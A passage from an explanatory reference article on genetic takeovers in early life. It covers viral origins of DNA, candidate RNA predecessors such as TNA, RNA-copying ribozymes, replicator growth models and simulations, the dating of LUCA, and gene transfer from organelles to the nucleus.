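The main objection is that genes pass between viruses and cells in both directions. A gene for making DNA found in a virus may have originated in a cell, and after billions of years it may be impossible to tell. The good evidence that cells adopted viral copying enzymes concerns cells that already had DNA, so it shows that viruses supplied replacement enzymes but not that they supplied DNA itself. A LUCA with a DNA genome would also rule out the versions of the hypothesis in which different viruses converted the domains to DNA separately.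 Viruses could still have invented DNA before LUCA, but then the differences between the domains would no longer be evidence for it.

If Forterre is right, DNA's rise was still a genetic takeover, because viruses depend on cells. But DNA would have begun in a parasite, and the host cells would have gained nothing from it at first.

### Did anything come before RNA?

Because RNA's sugar, ribose, is hard to make and RNA chains break easily in water, many chemists have looked for a simpler or tougher material that could have carried genes before RNA. Mineral crystals are one suggestion, but most of this work concerns relatives of RNA with the same bases but a different backbone. *Detection of Potential TNA and RNA Nucleoside Precursors in a Prebiotic Mixture* calls the later switch to RNA a "genetic takeover".

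Threose nucleic acid, or TNA, has a sugar with four carbon atoms where ribose has five. Its strands can pair with each other and with RNA and DNA. Peptide nucleic acid, or PNA, has no sugar or phosphate. Its backbone has the same kind of bond that links amino acids in a protein, which makes it more stable than RNA. It also pairs with RNA and DNA.

According to *Structural interpretation of the effects of threo-nucleotides on nonenzymatic template-directed polymerization*, a true ancestor of RNA would have to be able to pass its information to RNA and be copied without enzymes. TNA and PNA can pair with RNA, so in principle they could meet the first condition. A TNA strand could act as a template for a matching RNA strand, so the new genes wouldn't have to start from scratch, as organic genes do when they succeed clay.

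Until 2012 nobody knew whether TNA could fold into shapes that do anything useful. Yu, Zhang and Chaput (2012), in *Darwinian evolution of an alternative genetic system provides support for TNA*, tested this with artificial selection in the laboratory. They started with a large pool of different sequences, kept those that stuck to a chosen target, made more of them, and repeated the process. This produced a TNA molecule that bound tightly to its target but not to other molecules. They concluded that TNA "could have served" as an early genetic system.

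The result removes one reason for thinking that TNA could not have been a genetic material, but it doesn't show that TNA ever was one. Binding a target is much less than self-copying, and experimenters selected the molecule using modern equipment. Several other artificial nucleic acids also have catalytic sequences, and *The Grayness of the Origin of Life* reports calculations that found more than 200 possible structures with the same chemical formula as an RNA unit, most of them unexplored. If working in the laboratory were evidence that a molecule had once been a genetic material, it would be evidence for every one of these that worked.

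Traces in living organisms are much better evidence, but there are none of TNA or PNA. Cells make DNA nucleotides by altering RNA nucleotides, but no known cell makes RNA nucleotides by altering those of TNA. As with clay, the lack of traces doesn't rule out a takeover.

Some of the chemistry also suggests that TNA was more likely a contemporary of RNA. In *Selective Prebiotic Synthesis of α‐Threofuranosyl Cytidine by Photochemical Anomerization*, Colville and Powner (2021) made a TNA building block under conditions they consider plausible for the early Earth. They used reactions and intermediates that also lead to an RNA building block, and suggested that TNA may have coexisted with RNA. Their synthesis is evidence that TNA could have formed, but it undermines the idea that TNA was available when RNA was not.

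Higgs rejects any genetic polymer before RNA for a more general reason. Copying a sequence from one material to another doesn't copy its function, because function depends on how the molecule folds, and different backbones fold differently. A DNA strand with the same sequence as ribosomal RNA doesn't work as a ribosome. Once catalysts had evolved in one material, he argues, life could not change to another without starting again. The switch to DNA avoided this problem because DNA only had to store sequences, while RNA kept its other functions.

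This argument works well against a direct conversion, in which RNA copies of TNA genes immediately take over their functions. It is weaker against the kind of takeover that Cairns-Smith described, in which the new genetic material starts from nothing while the old genes keep the organism alive throughout the overlap. Nobody has shown that such a takeover happened, and Higgs gives good reason to think it would be slow and difficult, but he doesn't show that it is impossible. Higgs himself thinks that RNA competed with other short polymers before any of them had useful sequences, in which case it would have succeeded without replacing an established genetic material.

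### Shorter routes to RNA, and a mixed beginning

The search for a predecessor started from the assumption that RNA was too hard to make. In 2009 Matthew Powner and colleagues, working in John Sutherland's laboratory, found a way around the worst difficulties in making two of the four RNA nucleotides, those with C and U. Earlier chemists had tried to make ribose and the letters separately and then join them. The new route avoids this difficult join by building part of the sugar and part of the letter together from small molecules. Ultraviolet light then converts some of the C nucleotide into the U nucleotide. Cairns-Smith's dice calculation assumed 140 operations, and a route with only a few reactions makes that number much less convincing.

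The 2009 result is only a partial answer. A later paper from the same line of research, *Azoles as Auxiliaries and Intermediates in Prebiotic Nucleoside Synthesis*, acknowledges that two of the steps needed special environments or wasted useful material. *Making Molecules with Clay*, written a decade after the 2009 result, describes the search for a plausible route to the other two nucleotides as ongoing. Many proposed routes also produce non-standard letters alongside the standard ones, a problem that *Complex and Messy Prebiotic Chemistry* discusses at length. Higgs considers the case for a natural supply of RNA strong, but adds that he is not an organic chemist and that his judgement is second-hand.

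If RNA could have formed without a predecessor, it may still have had one, but there would be little to support the claim that TNA or PNA came first.

Similar chemistry also raises doubts about the switch from RNA to DNA. In 2020 Xu and colleagues found that one network of reactions could produce the RNA units for C and U together with two DNA units, one carrying adenine and the other hypoxanthine, which pairs with C much as guanine does. These four units give a working set of letters. In *Prebiotic Photochemical Coproduction of Purine Ribo- and Deoxyribonucleosides* (2021), Xu, Green and colleagues then used light and sulfite in an alkaline solution to make both the RNA and the DNA versions of the adenine and hypoxanthine units from a single starting compound. The scheme still lacked the DNA versions of the C and U units.

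If the units of both RNA and DNA were present from the beginning, the first genetic chains might have contained a mixture. Chains with a single kind of sugar are probably better templates than mixed ones, so copying could gradually have produced pure RNA and pure DNA. RNA would have become the catalyst and messenger, and DNA the permanent store. This separation would not have been a takeover, because neither material would have been a product of organisms that already used the other.

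The mixed account has to explain why cells now make DNA nucleotides from RNA nucleotides. One possibility is that the natural supply of DNA nucleotides ran out and organisms evolved ribonucleotide reductase to make their own, but there is no separate evidence for this extra step. Like the case for TNA, the mixed account is also weakened by relying on evidence of what chemistry could have produced rather than what organisms used. A takeover from RNA explains the reductase more directly, so it remains the better account, though it is less certain than it was before 2020.

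### RNA that copies RNA

An RNA genome needs something to copy it, and before proteins existed this would have been a ribozyme. Biologists have never found a general RNA-copying ribozyme in nature, and according to *The selfish ribosome*, there is no compelling evidence that the ribosome's core was once one. If such ribozymes existed, proteins later displaced them. Koonin and colleagues suggest that the protein that took over began by binding RNA and helping the ribozyme, then acquired the ability to copy RNA on its own.

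Laboratory ribozymes can at least show whether the missing step is possible. One obstacle is that paired strands are hard to separate. Separating a matched pair only 30 letters long may take nearly boiling water, which damages RNA, and the strands then rejoin within minutes, while copying takes hours or days. In *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025) report getting around this by supplying the building blocks as three-letter pieces, which stick to the separated strands and keep them apart until the ribozyme links the pieces together.

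Their procedure separates the strands with mild acid at 80°C, neutralises the solution, and freezes it at −7°C. Freezing concentrates the RNA in the liquid between the ice crystals, where the ribozyme works well. After four rounds, each original pair had produced about two new copies of one strand and one of the other. In a longer experiment starting from random sequences, Attwater and colleagues calculated that some short RNAs had multiplied up to 60,000-fold, after correcting for repeated dilution. But the ribozyme could copy only a fragment of itself, and the experimenters kept adding fresh supplies of it.

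QT45, the 45-letter ribozyme, comes closer, but it copied itself only when Gianni and colleagues supplied one ready-made six-letter piece, which kept finished strands from blocking the template. Its accuracy is also too low. Gianni and colleagues estimate that at its current error rate, working versions would make up less than 0.5 percent of a population. At 97.4 percent accuracy per letter, which another ribozyme has reached, the figure would be about 12 percent. *Brave new RNA world(s)* says that systems of this kind may still be far from open-ended evolution.

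QT45's small size is probably its most important feature. Earlier RNA-copying ribozymes were roughly 150 to 300 letters long, and it was hard to see how anything that large could have formed by chance. Gianni and colleagues found three unrelated short ribozymes in a starting pool of about 10¹³ sequences. That pool was a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so there may be many more such ribozymes. This makes it easier to believe that RNA could have arisen without a predecessor.

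The preprint *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex* (Strutzenberg, Horning and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parts of another RNA-copying ribozyme are arranged much like those of the protein enzymes that copy nucleic acids. Because that ribozyme evolved in a laboratory, the similarity is probably due to the requirements of copying rather than shared ancestry.

Like the TNA experiment, these results are not direct evidence about the past. But RNA, unlike TNA, left traces in every living cell, so biologists already had reason to believe in an RNA stage. The ribozymes help explain how that stage could have worked. They have no bearing on whether DNA later replaced RNA or arose beside it.

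| Replacement | Evidence | Main rival account |
|---|---|---|
| RNA by DNA | Strong but indirect: cells make DNA's building blocks from RNA's, and RNA still forms the core of the ribosome | RNA and DNA units formed together and later separated into different roles |
| TNA, PNA or a similar polymer by RNA | Weak: the molecules pair with RNA, and TNA can fold into a working shape, but cells contain no trace of either as a genetic material | RNA formed directly from simple chemicals |
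| Mineral crystals by nucleic acids | Very weak: some crystals copy patterns imperfectly, but nobody has shown that they evolved or made useful organic molecules | RNA formed directly, perhaps with minerals as catalysts |

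## What decides whether a new replicator displaces the old one, and how fast?

A new replicator starts out rare while the incumbent is common, and it spreads only if it multiplies faster per copy than the incumbent. Whether it does depends on how copies of the same replicator affect one another and on how much the new replicator still needs the old one. DNA's greater durability therefore isn't enough to explain how it could have replaced RNA.

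### Exponential growth and the length of a sweep

Suppose two replicators use the same limited supply of building blocks but otherwise leave each other alone. Each then grows in proportion to its own numbers:

dx/dt = rx

Here x is the number of copies, t is time, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and r is the growth rate per copy. If the newcomer's r is higher than the incumbent's by s, the selection coefficient, the ratio of newcomers to incumbents grows by a factor of e^(st) in time t, where e is about 2.72. A shortage that lowers both growth rates by the same amount doesn't change this factor.

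When a new replicator goes from a 1 percent share to a 99 percent share, the ratio of new to old rises from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes 2 ln(99)/s, or about 9.2/s, where s is the new replicator's advantage. If s is 0.01 per generation, the sweep takes about 920 generations, which is between five and six weeks for bacteria that divide every hour and about 23,000 years for a species with 25-year generations. If s is 1 per generation, it takes about nine generations. If the advantage changes along the way, the sweep ends when s, added up over time, reaches 9.2.

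The rise from one in a million to 1 percent takes another 9.2/s, so a newcomer can be too rare to notice for as long as it later takes to displace the incumbent.

Szathmáry derives the basic result in *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*, an essay about money. Compound interest follows the same equation as replicator growth, and he suggests that central banks could reduce inequality by changing the growth law.

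The fitter type wins only if both types depend on the same limiting supply. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* points out that four kinds of nucleotide could support up to four coexisting pairs of complementary strands. The equation also leaves out chance. A single new molecule can break up before anything copies it, however good a replicator it is.

### Parabolic growth, in which both types survive

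Copies of a replicator often interfere with further copying. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported the first artificial molecule that copies itself, a strand of six DNA letters. Two shorter pieces line up along the strand, which helps them join into a new strand identical to the first. The new strand can separate and later pair with another strand, but a paired strand can't act as a template. As copies become more common, a larger share of them are paired.

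In *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) show why this growth follows a square root. Two single strands have to meet to form a pair, so pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of single strands. Pairs fall apart at a rate proportional to their own number. When the two rates balance, the number of single strands is proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. If nearly all strands are in pairs, the number of single strands, which serve as the working templates, therefore grows only as the square root of the total.

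A more general growth law covers this case and the exponential one:

dx/dt = kx^p

The rate constant k measures how fast a type copies itself, and p is the growth order. Exponential growth has p = 1, and von Kiedrowski's strands have p = 1/2, which chemists call parabolic growth. At p = 1/2 the growth rate per copy is k/√x, where x is the number of copies, so it rises as a type becomes rarer. If outflow removes the same fraction of each type and keeps the total constant, the numbers of the two types stop changing when k/√x is the same for both, which happens when they are in proportion to k².

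A newcomer with twice the incumbent's rate constant therefore ends up with four fifths of the total, and the incumbent keeps a fifth. A newcomer with half the incumbent's rate constant also establishes itself and ends up with a fifth. Szathmáry and Gladkih pointed this out in 1989, and Szathmáry later called it "survival of everybody". Varga and Szathmáry proved that any number of such types settle into a single equilibrium in which all of them survive.

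The incumbent's share shrinks quickly as p approaches 1. With the same twofold advantage, the newcomer outnumbers the incumbent by 32 to 1 at p = 4/5, by 1,024 to 1 at p = 9/10, and by about 10³⁰ to 1 at p = 0.99. Szathmáry notes that growth this close to exponential would drive the incumbent extinct in a real system, because a population can't contain less than one copy.

Lifson and Lifson objected in 1999 that real molecules also break down. They added spontaneous decay to the equations and argued that coexistence then disappears. Scheuring and Szathmáry replied in 2001 that coexistence returns if paired strands decay as well as single strands.

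Meszéna and Szathmáry explain the difference by counting the copies that a strand makes in its lifetime. If pairs never decay, time in a pair delays a strand's copying but doesn't reduce the number of copies it makes, so crowding doesn't hold back the common type for good, and the better replicator wins. If pairs do decay, a strand may break down while paired, so crowding reduces the common type's offspring. When single and paired strands decay at the same rate, a newcomer can enter if its rate constant exceeds the incumbent's rate constant times the fraction of incumbent strands that are single. For example, if only one in five incumbent strands is single, a newcomer can enter with a rate constant just over a fifth of the incumbent's.

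This account comes from one side of the argument, since Szathmáry also co-wrote the reply. The same journal issue carried a further response, *Coexistence and Darwinian selection among replicators* (2001). The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about pairs. A steady outflow removes paired and single strands equally, so it acts like equal decay and allows coexistence. A mineral surface could make selection for faster copying possible again if pairs stick to it better than single strands do, because water would then wash the single strands away faster.

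Coexistence also requires each type to obstruct mainly its own replication. If the newcomer's strands pair with the incumbent's as readily as with their own, rarity doesn't protect the weaker replicator, and the better one wins. This could have happened if RNA competed with DNA, TNA or PNA, since RNA pairs with all three. A nucleic acid that succeeded clay would not have had this problem, since its strands don't base-pair with clay crystals.

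The square-root law can't be right for very rare types, because it makes their growth rate per copy rise without limit, so that nothing can ever die out. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) avoid this by tracking single and paired strands separately. Strands of a rare type seldom meet each other, so the type grows exponentially at a rate with an upper limit. A type disappears if even this maximum rate is lower than the rate of outflow. Only a limited range of types can then coexist, although the range widens as replicators become more concentrated.

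A newcomer whose strands don't pair up again after they separate grows exponentially at any concentration, and Kovács and colleagues find that it can dominate parabolic incumbents even if it copies itself more slowly. In an example calculated for this reference from their equations, an incumbent copies itself at a rate of 5 but pairs up readily, while a newcomer copies itself at a rate of only 1.3 but doesn't pair up again. (The other constants match those of one of the replicators in their simulations.) The newcomer makes up 57 percent of the total when the total concentration is 2, and 96 percent when it is 20, because the incumbent's concentration stays the same. Chance fluctuations could then eliminate the incumbent. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts* (2023) reports that chemists have focused on building molecules that grow exponentially because these exclude one another,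 as natural selection in the usual sense requires.

### Growth that favours the common type

Copies can also help one another replicate. In *The Hypercycle* (1979), Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied rings of replicators in which each member helps to copy the next. A simpler example is an RNA that copies other RNAs of its own kind. Two of them must meet to make each new copy, one as the catalyst and one as the template, so the growth rate is proportional to the square of their number and p = 2.

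The growth rate per copy is now kx, so it rises as a type becomes more common. A newcomer with a 1 percent share grows faster than the incumbent only if its rate constant is more than 99 times as large, because 0.01 times its rate constant must exceed 0.99 times the incumbent's. At a share of one in a million, its rate constant would have to be about a million times as large.

When p = 2, a newcomer that is twice as good at copying itself as the incumbent gains only if it already makes up more than a third of the total. If it starts at 1 percent, it dies out, so an inferior incumbent can last indefinitely just because it came first. From the same 1 percent start, the newcomer would take over completely at p = 1 and rise to 80 percent at p = 1/2.

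This barrier is lower if the population is divided into small groups. Only molecules that meet one another count towards the share, so a few newcomers could be the majority in a small pool or a newly divided cell. A newcomer could also become common with outside help, for instance if organisms made it for another purpose before it began to copy itself. Cairns-Smith's early RNA-like chains would have started this way.

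Eigen and Schuster wanted to explain how different replicators could coexist without the fastest one excluding the rest. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes the hypercycle as the first attempt to solve that problem, but gives several reasons why it may fail. Parasites are a general danger for replicators that depend on one another. A molecule that the others help copy, but that doesn't help copy them, can multiply at their expense until nothing is left to copy it.

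### Simulating the rise of DNA

Parasites may also have given DNA its first advantage over RNA. Most explanations of DNA's success start from its stability, but Forterre, who traces DNA to viruses, objects that stability mainly helps by allowing a longer genome, which would not have immediately benefited the first users of DNA. In *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011) used computer simulations to test whether DNA could have spread without any chemical advantage.

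In these models, RNA can be a template or a catalyst that copies other molecules, but DNA can only be a template. The two materials are otherwise identical, and they compete for the same building blocks. Copying takes time, and an RNA that is busy copying another molecule can't serve as a template itself. This gives an advantage to parasites, which never copy anything and so are always available as templates. DNA removes the conflict between the two roles because it can store the sequences while RNA does the copying.

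The drawback of adding DNA is a slower cycle. An RNA-only system needs just one kind of molecule, an RNA that copies RNA. A system with DNA needs two kinds of catalyst, one that makes RNA and one that makes DNA, and a DNA template for each.

In one version of the model, the molecules sit on a grid of about a million squares and interact only with their neighbours. The simulation begins with RNA catalysts and parasites. Once the population settles, rare mutations turn RNA-making catalysts into DNA-making ones. A DNA-based system evolved, but it didn't displace the RNA-only system. The RNA-only replicators spread across the grid in waves, which parasites destroyed from behind. The DNA-based replicators formed clumps that resisted parasites but grew slowly, leaving gaps that the RNA-only replicators could fill.

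Each system depended on the other or on their parasites. When Takeuchi and colleagues removed the parasites, the RNAs that read DNA went extinct. When they removed the RNA-only replicators, the DNA-based system evolved new ones.

They also traced ancestry to test whether DNA had become the hereditary material. In more than 98 percent of 200 trials, all the catalysts that read DNA to make RNA descended from DNA templates. For the catalysts that copy DNA, the figure was 100 percent. DNA had therefore replaced RNA as the hereditary material in one system but not in another, and both systems still used RNA as the catalyst.

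The second version put the molecules inside compartments that grow and divide like simple cells. The DNA-based system did spread through the population, but some compartments lost their DNA-making catalysts by chance. These RNA-only compartments multiplied faster and began to take over. Their catalysts then evolved to do less copying, because an RNA that copies others less often is available as a template more often. Eventually the DNA-based compartments outcompeted them, and the cycle started again.

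DNA had an advantage in this version because it slowed the decline of the catalysts. When Takeuchi and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a tenth, the catalysts declined more slowly even without DNA, and the RNA-only system won. It also won when the compartments were small enough, because selection between compartments did more to keep the catalysts working. When copying was instantaneous, DNA didn't evolve under the original conditions of either version.

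The simulations show that DNA could have been a net advantage from the start, provided that parasites or failing catalysts were a serious enough problem. They don't show that this happened, and DNA didn't permanently eliminate RNA-only replicators in either version. Separating storage from catalysis doesn't necessarily require a new material. In *The origin of a primordial genome through spontaneous symmetry breaking*, Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Kaneko (2017) simulated one kind of molecule whose two complementary strands divided the work, with one becoming a common catalyst and the other a rare template.

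*The emergence of DNA in the RNA world* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2015) simulates DNA with chemical advantages over RNA. The DNA breaks a hundredth as often, is copied with a tenth as many errors, and is less likely to fold up when it should be acting as a template. The model begins with simple cells that have an RNA chromosome and several ribozymes. One extra ribozyme turns RNA's building blocks into DNA's, as the enzyme ribonucleotide reductase does today.

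When this ribozyme was moderately active, DNA and RNA chromosomes coexisted for a long time. Then cells without the ribozyme began to replace the others. Their genetic material was worse, but they kept the building blocks that their other ribozymes needed. DNA did better when Ma and colleagues made conditions worse for RNA. In one run, they made RNA fold up more and break ten times as often, and DNA took over completely, starting from a single surviving cell that had the gene for DNA synthesis.

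In a later stage of the model, the cells had larger genomes and could no longer survive if they stopped making DNA. DNA's advantage was small and reversible at first, grew when conditions changed, and became irreversible once the cells relied on DNA.

### When the newcomer needs the incumbent

The DNA in both simulations needed RNA to copy it, so it could not have survived without the material it was competing with. The growth laws above leave out this kind of dependence. The following model is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Let the newcomer's growth rate per copy be

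aH + b − d

where H is the abundance of the incumbent, a is the growth that the newcomer gets from each unit of incumbent, b is the growth that it can achieve with no incumbent at all, and d is its rate of loss. A higher b means more autonomy.

While b is less than d, the newcomer dies out if H stays below (d − b)/a, because it loses copies faster than it makes them. With a = 1, d = 0.5 and b = 0.2, this threshold is 0.3. If H stays at 0.2, the newcomer shrinks at a rate of 0.1, halving about every seven units of time.

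Such a newcomer harms itself if it displaces too much of the incumbent. Its growth slows as H falls and stops when H reaches 0.3. Below that, the newcomer declines, which may let the incumbent recover. This dependence gives the incumbent some protection, even if the newcomer is better at everything except surviving alone.

The protection can fail. The newcomer stops growing when H falls to 0.3, but by then it may be abundant enough to keep driving H down. If the incumbent disappears before the newcomer's numbers have fallen far enough, the newcomer's growth rate becomes b − d, or −0.3, and it dies out too.

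This kind of overshoot happened in the simulation by Ma and colleagues. When they made the ribozyme that produces DNA's building blocks 25 times as active as in the moderate case, DNA at first increased. But the conversion used up the material for RNA, including the ribozymes that copied the DNA, and the whole system collapsed. The collapse was total because they had switched on the ribozyme everywhere at once. When they switched it on after many cells had already lost the gene for it, only the cells that still had the gene died out. Separation also limited the damage in Takeuchi and colleagues' grid. Parasites could destroy everything in a well-mixed population, but on the grid they wiped out their hosts in one place while replicators elsewhere kept going.

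Competition among newcomers can also lower the floor. Suppose a variant appears with b = 0.3 and the same a and d. Its floor is 0.2, so it keeps growing when H is 0.25, while the original newcomer, with a floor of 0.3, declines. If the variant drives H down to that level, it displaces the original, and a still more autonomous variant can later displace it in the same way. The incumbent then gradually loses its protection, even though no newcomer gains anything directly from harming it. This won't happen if the extra autonomy has too large a drawback, for example if the variant gets so much less from each unit of incumbent that its floor is no lower.

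As b rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the floor falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and it reaches zero at b = 0.5, when b equals d. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 lets the newcomer survive the incumbent's extinction, though it would barely change how fast the newcomer grows while the incumbent is still common. Above 0.5, the newcomer's dependence no longer protects the incumbent, which may still persist if the two don't compete much or if its own growth keeps it going.

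## Were the known replacements gradual or abrupt?

A replacement has at least four durations. The wait is the time before a newcomer that can carry heritable information appears. The overlap is the time when both the incumbent and the newcomer carry it. The sweep is the part of the overlap when the newcomer goes from rare to nearly universal. The loss of the incumbent starts when selection stops maintaining it, and may never finish.

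A replacement can be gradual by one of these measures and abrupt by another. Suppose bacteria that divide every hour exist for 100 million years before one of them acquires a new genetic material. If the new material gives an advantage of 1 percent per generation, its sweep through the population takes less than six weeks. The old material might remain in the cells for another million years if it does them little harm.

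### An upper limit from the last universal common ancestor

The switch from RNA to DNA happened too long ago to date directly. The closest available date is for the last universal common ancestor (LUCA). *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.

Moody and colleagues dated LUCA with a molecular clock, which converts the differences between related genes into time. Fossils and chemical traces in rocks set the rate. The root of a gene tree is hard to date this way because there is no evidence of how fast the genes were changing before it. They therefore chose five pairs of genes that arose by duplication before LUCA. The duplication is then the root of each tree, and LUCA appears twice, once for each copy. Both appearances must be the same age,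 and one fossil can calibrate both halves of the tree, which reduces the uncertainty.

The collision that formed the Moon, about 4.51 billion years ago, would have sterilised the planet. If LUCA had a DNA genome, life had to begin and DNA had to replace RNA in the 180 to 420 million years between the collision and LUCA. Any earlier replacement, such as RNA replacing clay, also has to fit into that interval. Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, put the first habitable environments at 4.3 or 4.4 billion years ago, which leaves only 100 to 200 million years.

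These figures limit the total time but set no minimum for any one replacement. They are consistent with a sweep of a few weeks or an extremely slow one. At one generation a day, and ignoring chance, a newcomer with an advantage of only one part in four billion per generation could take over within 100 million years.

Moody and colleagues call the interval surprisingly short, since they estimate that LUCA already had about 2,600 proteins. *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life* describes the path to LUCA as "long and complicated". Both can be right, because even 100 million years is enough time for an enormous number of microbial generations.

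LUCA's date is disputed. According to Quanta Magazine's *All Life on Earth Today Descended From a Single Cell. Meet LUCA*, the oldest traces of life go back only about 3.5 billion years, so molecular-clock dating requires extrapolating over some 700 million years. Forterre told the magazine that he finds it very difficult to imagine LUCA living more than 4 billion years ago, because the Earth needed longer to cool after the Moon formed. He also doubts that anyone can accurately infer how fast evolution was going then. Moody and colleagues give a wider range of 3.94 to 4.52 billion years across their analyses. The youngest date would put LUCA 570 million years after the Moon formed.

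Other molecular clock studies give different dates. In *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, Boden, Ni and colleagues (2026) estimated 4.38 to 4.39 billion years. But they assumed that life could not be older than 4.40 billion years, the age of the oldest evidence for liquid water, and an estimate so close to that limit probably depends heavily on it. Later papers that use the 4.2-billion-year date do not always check it independently. For example, *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*, which tests whether early proteins used fewer kinds of amino acid, takes its dates from Moody and colleagues.

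The upper limit also depends on LUCA having a DNA genome, as it does in most reconstructions, according to Goldman and Becerra. If bacteria and archaea instead completed the switch to DNA separately, the limit for bacteria depends on when their own last common ancestor lived. Boden and colleagues date this ancestor to between 4.31 and 3.67 billion years ago, so bacteria could have finished the switch up to 840 million years after the Moon formed.

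Even a firm date for LUCA would apply only to our line of descent. Moody and colleagues think LUCA lived among other lineages that have since died out. Some of these could have kept RNA genomes long after LUCA's ancestors switched to DNA, and nobody knows when the last of them disappeared.

### Why the sweep left no record

Fossils can't show how quickly DNA replaced RNA. Neither molecule survives for billions of years, so a fossil cell from that period would not show which one it had used.

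Gene trees can date a split between lineages only if both branches have living descendants. Every known cell has a DNA genome, so unless LUCA had an RNA genome, no surviving lineage of cells split off before or during the switch from RNA to DNA. The duplicated genes that Moody and colleagues used are older than LUCA, but they don't show whether RNA or DNA carried them. A switch that took a thousand years and one that took 100 million years could leave the same tree.

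Biologists have found no living cell with an RNA genome. Finding one would help a great deal, because if its ancestors had always had RNA genomes, our own lineage must have switched to DNA after the two lineages split.

### What RNA kept

RNA is no longer the permanent genome of cells, but cells still need it to make proteins, as LUCA apparently did. RNA has therefore kept this role for about four billion years, with no sign of a gradual loss. It isn't redundant there, so selection continues to maintain it. The replacement of RNA is partial, rather than a complete replacement still in progress.

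RNA is also still the hereditary material of some viruses, including those that cause influenza and Covid-19. In this sense the overlap between RNA and DNA has not ended, but its length depends on how RNA viruses originated. If they descend without a break from early RNA replicators, the overlap is probably about four billion years old. If they arose later, from the RNA of cells that already had DNA genomes, RNA may have disappeared as a hereditary material and then returned.

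Moody and colleagues infer that LUCA had proteins that cut and bind RNA, related to the ones that many bacteria now use against viruses. This suggests that viruses were already attacking cells, but it doesn't establish what the viruses' genomes were made of.

DNA presumably depended at first on organisms with RNA genes. RNA genomes now persist only where cells with DNA support them. RNA viruses need a host's ribosomes to make their proteins, and every known host has a DNA genome.

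### Genes that moved to the nucleus

Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, and mitochondria descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Both still have their own DNA, but very little. According to *Patterns of Genomic Integration of Nuclear Chloroplast DNA Fragments in Plant Species*, a chloroplast has about 100 protein-coding genes, while cyanobacteria, the group from which chloroplasts descend, have more than 5,000. Human mitochondria have 13 protein-coding genes.

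Many of the missing genes disappeared because the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's DNA, already had genes for the same jobs. Others moved to the nucleus. *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome* (Sheppard and Timmis, 2009) cites an estimate that about 4,500 nuclear genes in thale cress, a plant that geneticists often study, came from chloroplasts or their ancestors. That is about 18 percent of the plant's nuclear genes.

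Biologists have measured how often chloroplast DNA moves into the nucleus. In an experiment published in 2003, they gave tobacco chloroplasts a gene that was designed to work only in the nucleus, where it would make the plant resistant to the antibiotic kanamycin. They used pollen from the modified plants to fertilise ordinary tobacco and tested about 250,000 of the offspring. Seedlings inherit their chloroplasts almost entirely from the mother, so a seedling could be resistant only if the gene had moved into the nucleus on the father's side. Sixteen seedlings were resistant, or about one for every 16,000 pollen grains. Sheppard and Timmis give a range of one in 11,000 to one in 16,000 for this rate. Movement is much rarer in the rest of the plant, at about one in five million cells according to *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution*.

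At the lower of the two pollen rates, a tobacco field that sheds a billion pollen grains produces more than 60,000 that carry a newly moved copy of the gene. Yet chloroplasts have kept about 100 genes for about a billion years or more, so the movement of DNA is evidently not the slow part of the replacement.

Much of the DNA that moves into the nucleus is later lost. Sheppard and Timmis followed nine plants with the resistance gene in the nucleus and found it clearly unstable in five. In three of these, some seed capsules produced no resistant offspring because the plant had deleted the gene from the cells that formed those capsules.

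An ordinary chloroplast gene needs new control sequences to work in the nucleus, and usually also a section that directs the finished protein back to the chloroplast. *Plastid genes in motion* (Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung, 2026) identifies insertion into the nuclear genome as the main bottleneck for DNA transfer. Chloroplast DNA enters the genome at breaks, which cells normally repair. Tobacco plants that lack some of the repair enzymes acquire chloroplast DNA much more often.

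Once a copy in the nucleus works, the chloroplast's copy becomes redundant and harmful mutations can build up in it. Zhong and colleagues describe a gene partway through this loss, the chloroplast gene *rps16* in thale cress. A nuclear gene has taken over its work. The chloroplast still copies *rps16* into RNA, but the gene no longer functions.

Lloyd and Timmis (2011), in *Endosybiotic evolution in action*, report that the vast majority of gene transfers happened shortly after the bacteria began living inside host cells, although the process continues today. Nobody can tell whether the early burst of transfers from mitochondria took one million years or several hundred million, because the dates are too uncertain. The last common ancestor of all eukaryotes already had mitochondria, but *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* lists estimates of its age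 that range from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years. Each transferred gene might still have spread through its population quickly, and a long series of quick sweeps can look gradual over a long timescale.

The transfer of organelle genes to the nucleus was not a genetic takeover, because the old and new copies of each gene are both DNA. A gene that moves to the nucleus also keeps its sequence, whereas organic genes could not have copied a sequence from clay. The transfer resembles a takeover in what happens after a gene becomes redundant. Chloroplasts and mitochondria lost nearly all their genes, but most of these organelles have kept a small remnant for a very long time.

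### A new letter in bacterial DNA

In 2011, a team led by Rupert Mutzel and Philippe Marlière reported a much faster change. They had evolved the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to use chlorouracil instead of thymine in its DNA. The two molecules are nearly the same size, but chlorouracil has a chlorine atom where thymine has a methyl group.

The team started with bacteria that could not make thymine and grew them in automated devices with increasing amounts of chlorouracil, according to *Systematic substitution of thymine by 5-chlorouracil in the DNA of Escherichia coli*, an account by CEA, the French research organisation that took part. The devices switched the bacteria between a growth medium with thymine and one with chlorouracil, according to Chemistry World. Bacteria that coped better with chlorouracil left more descendants.

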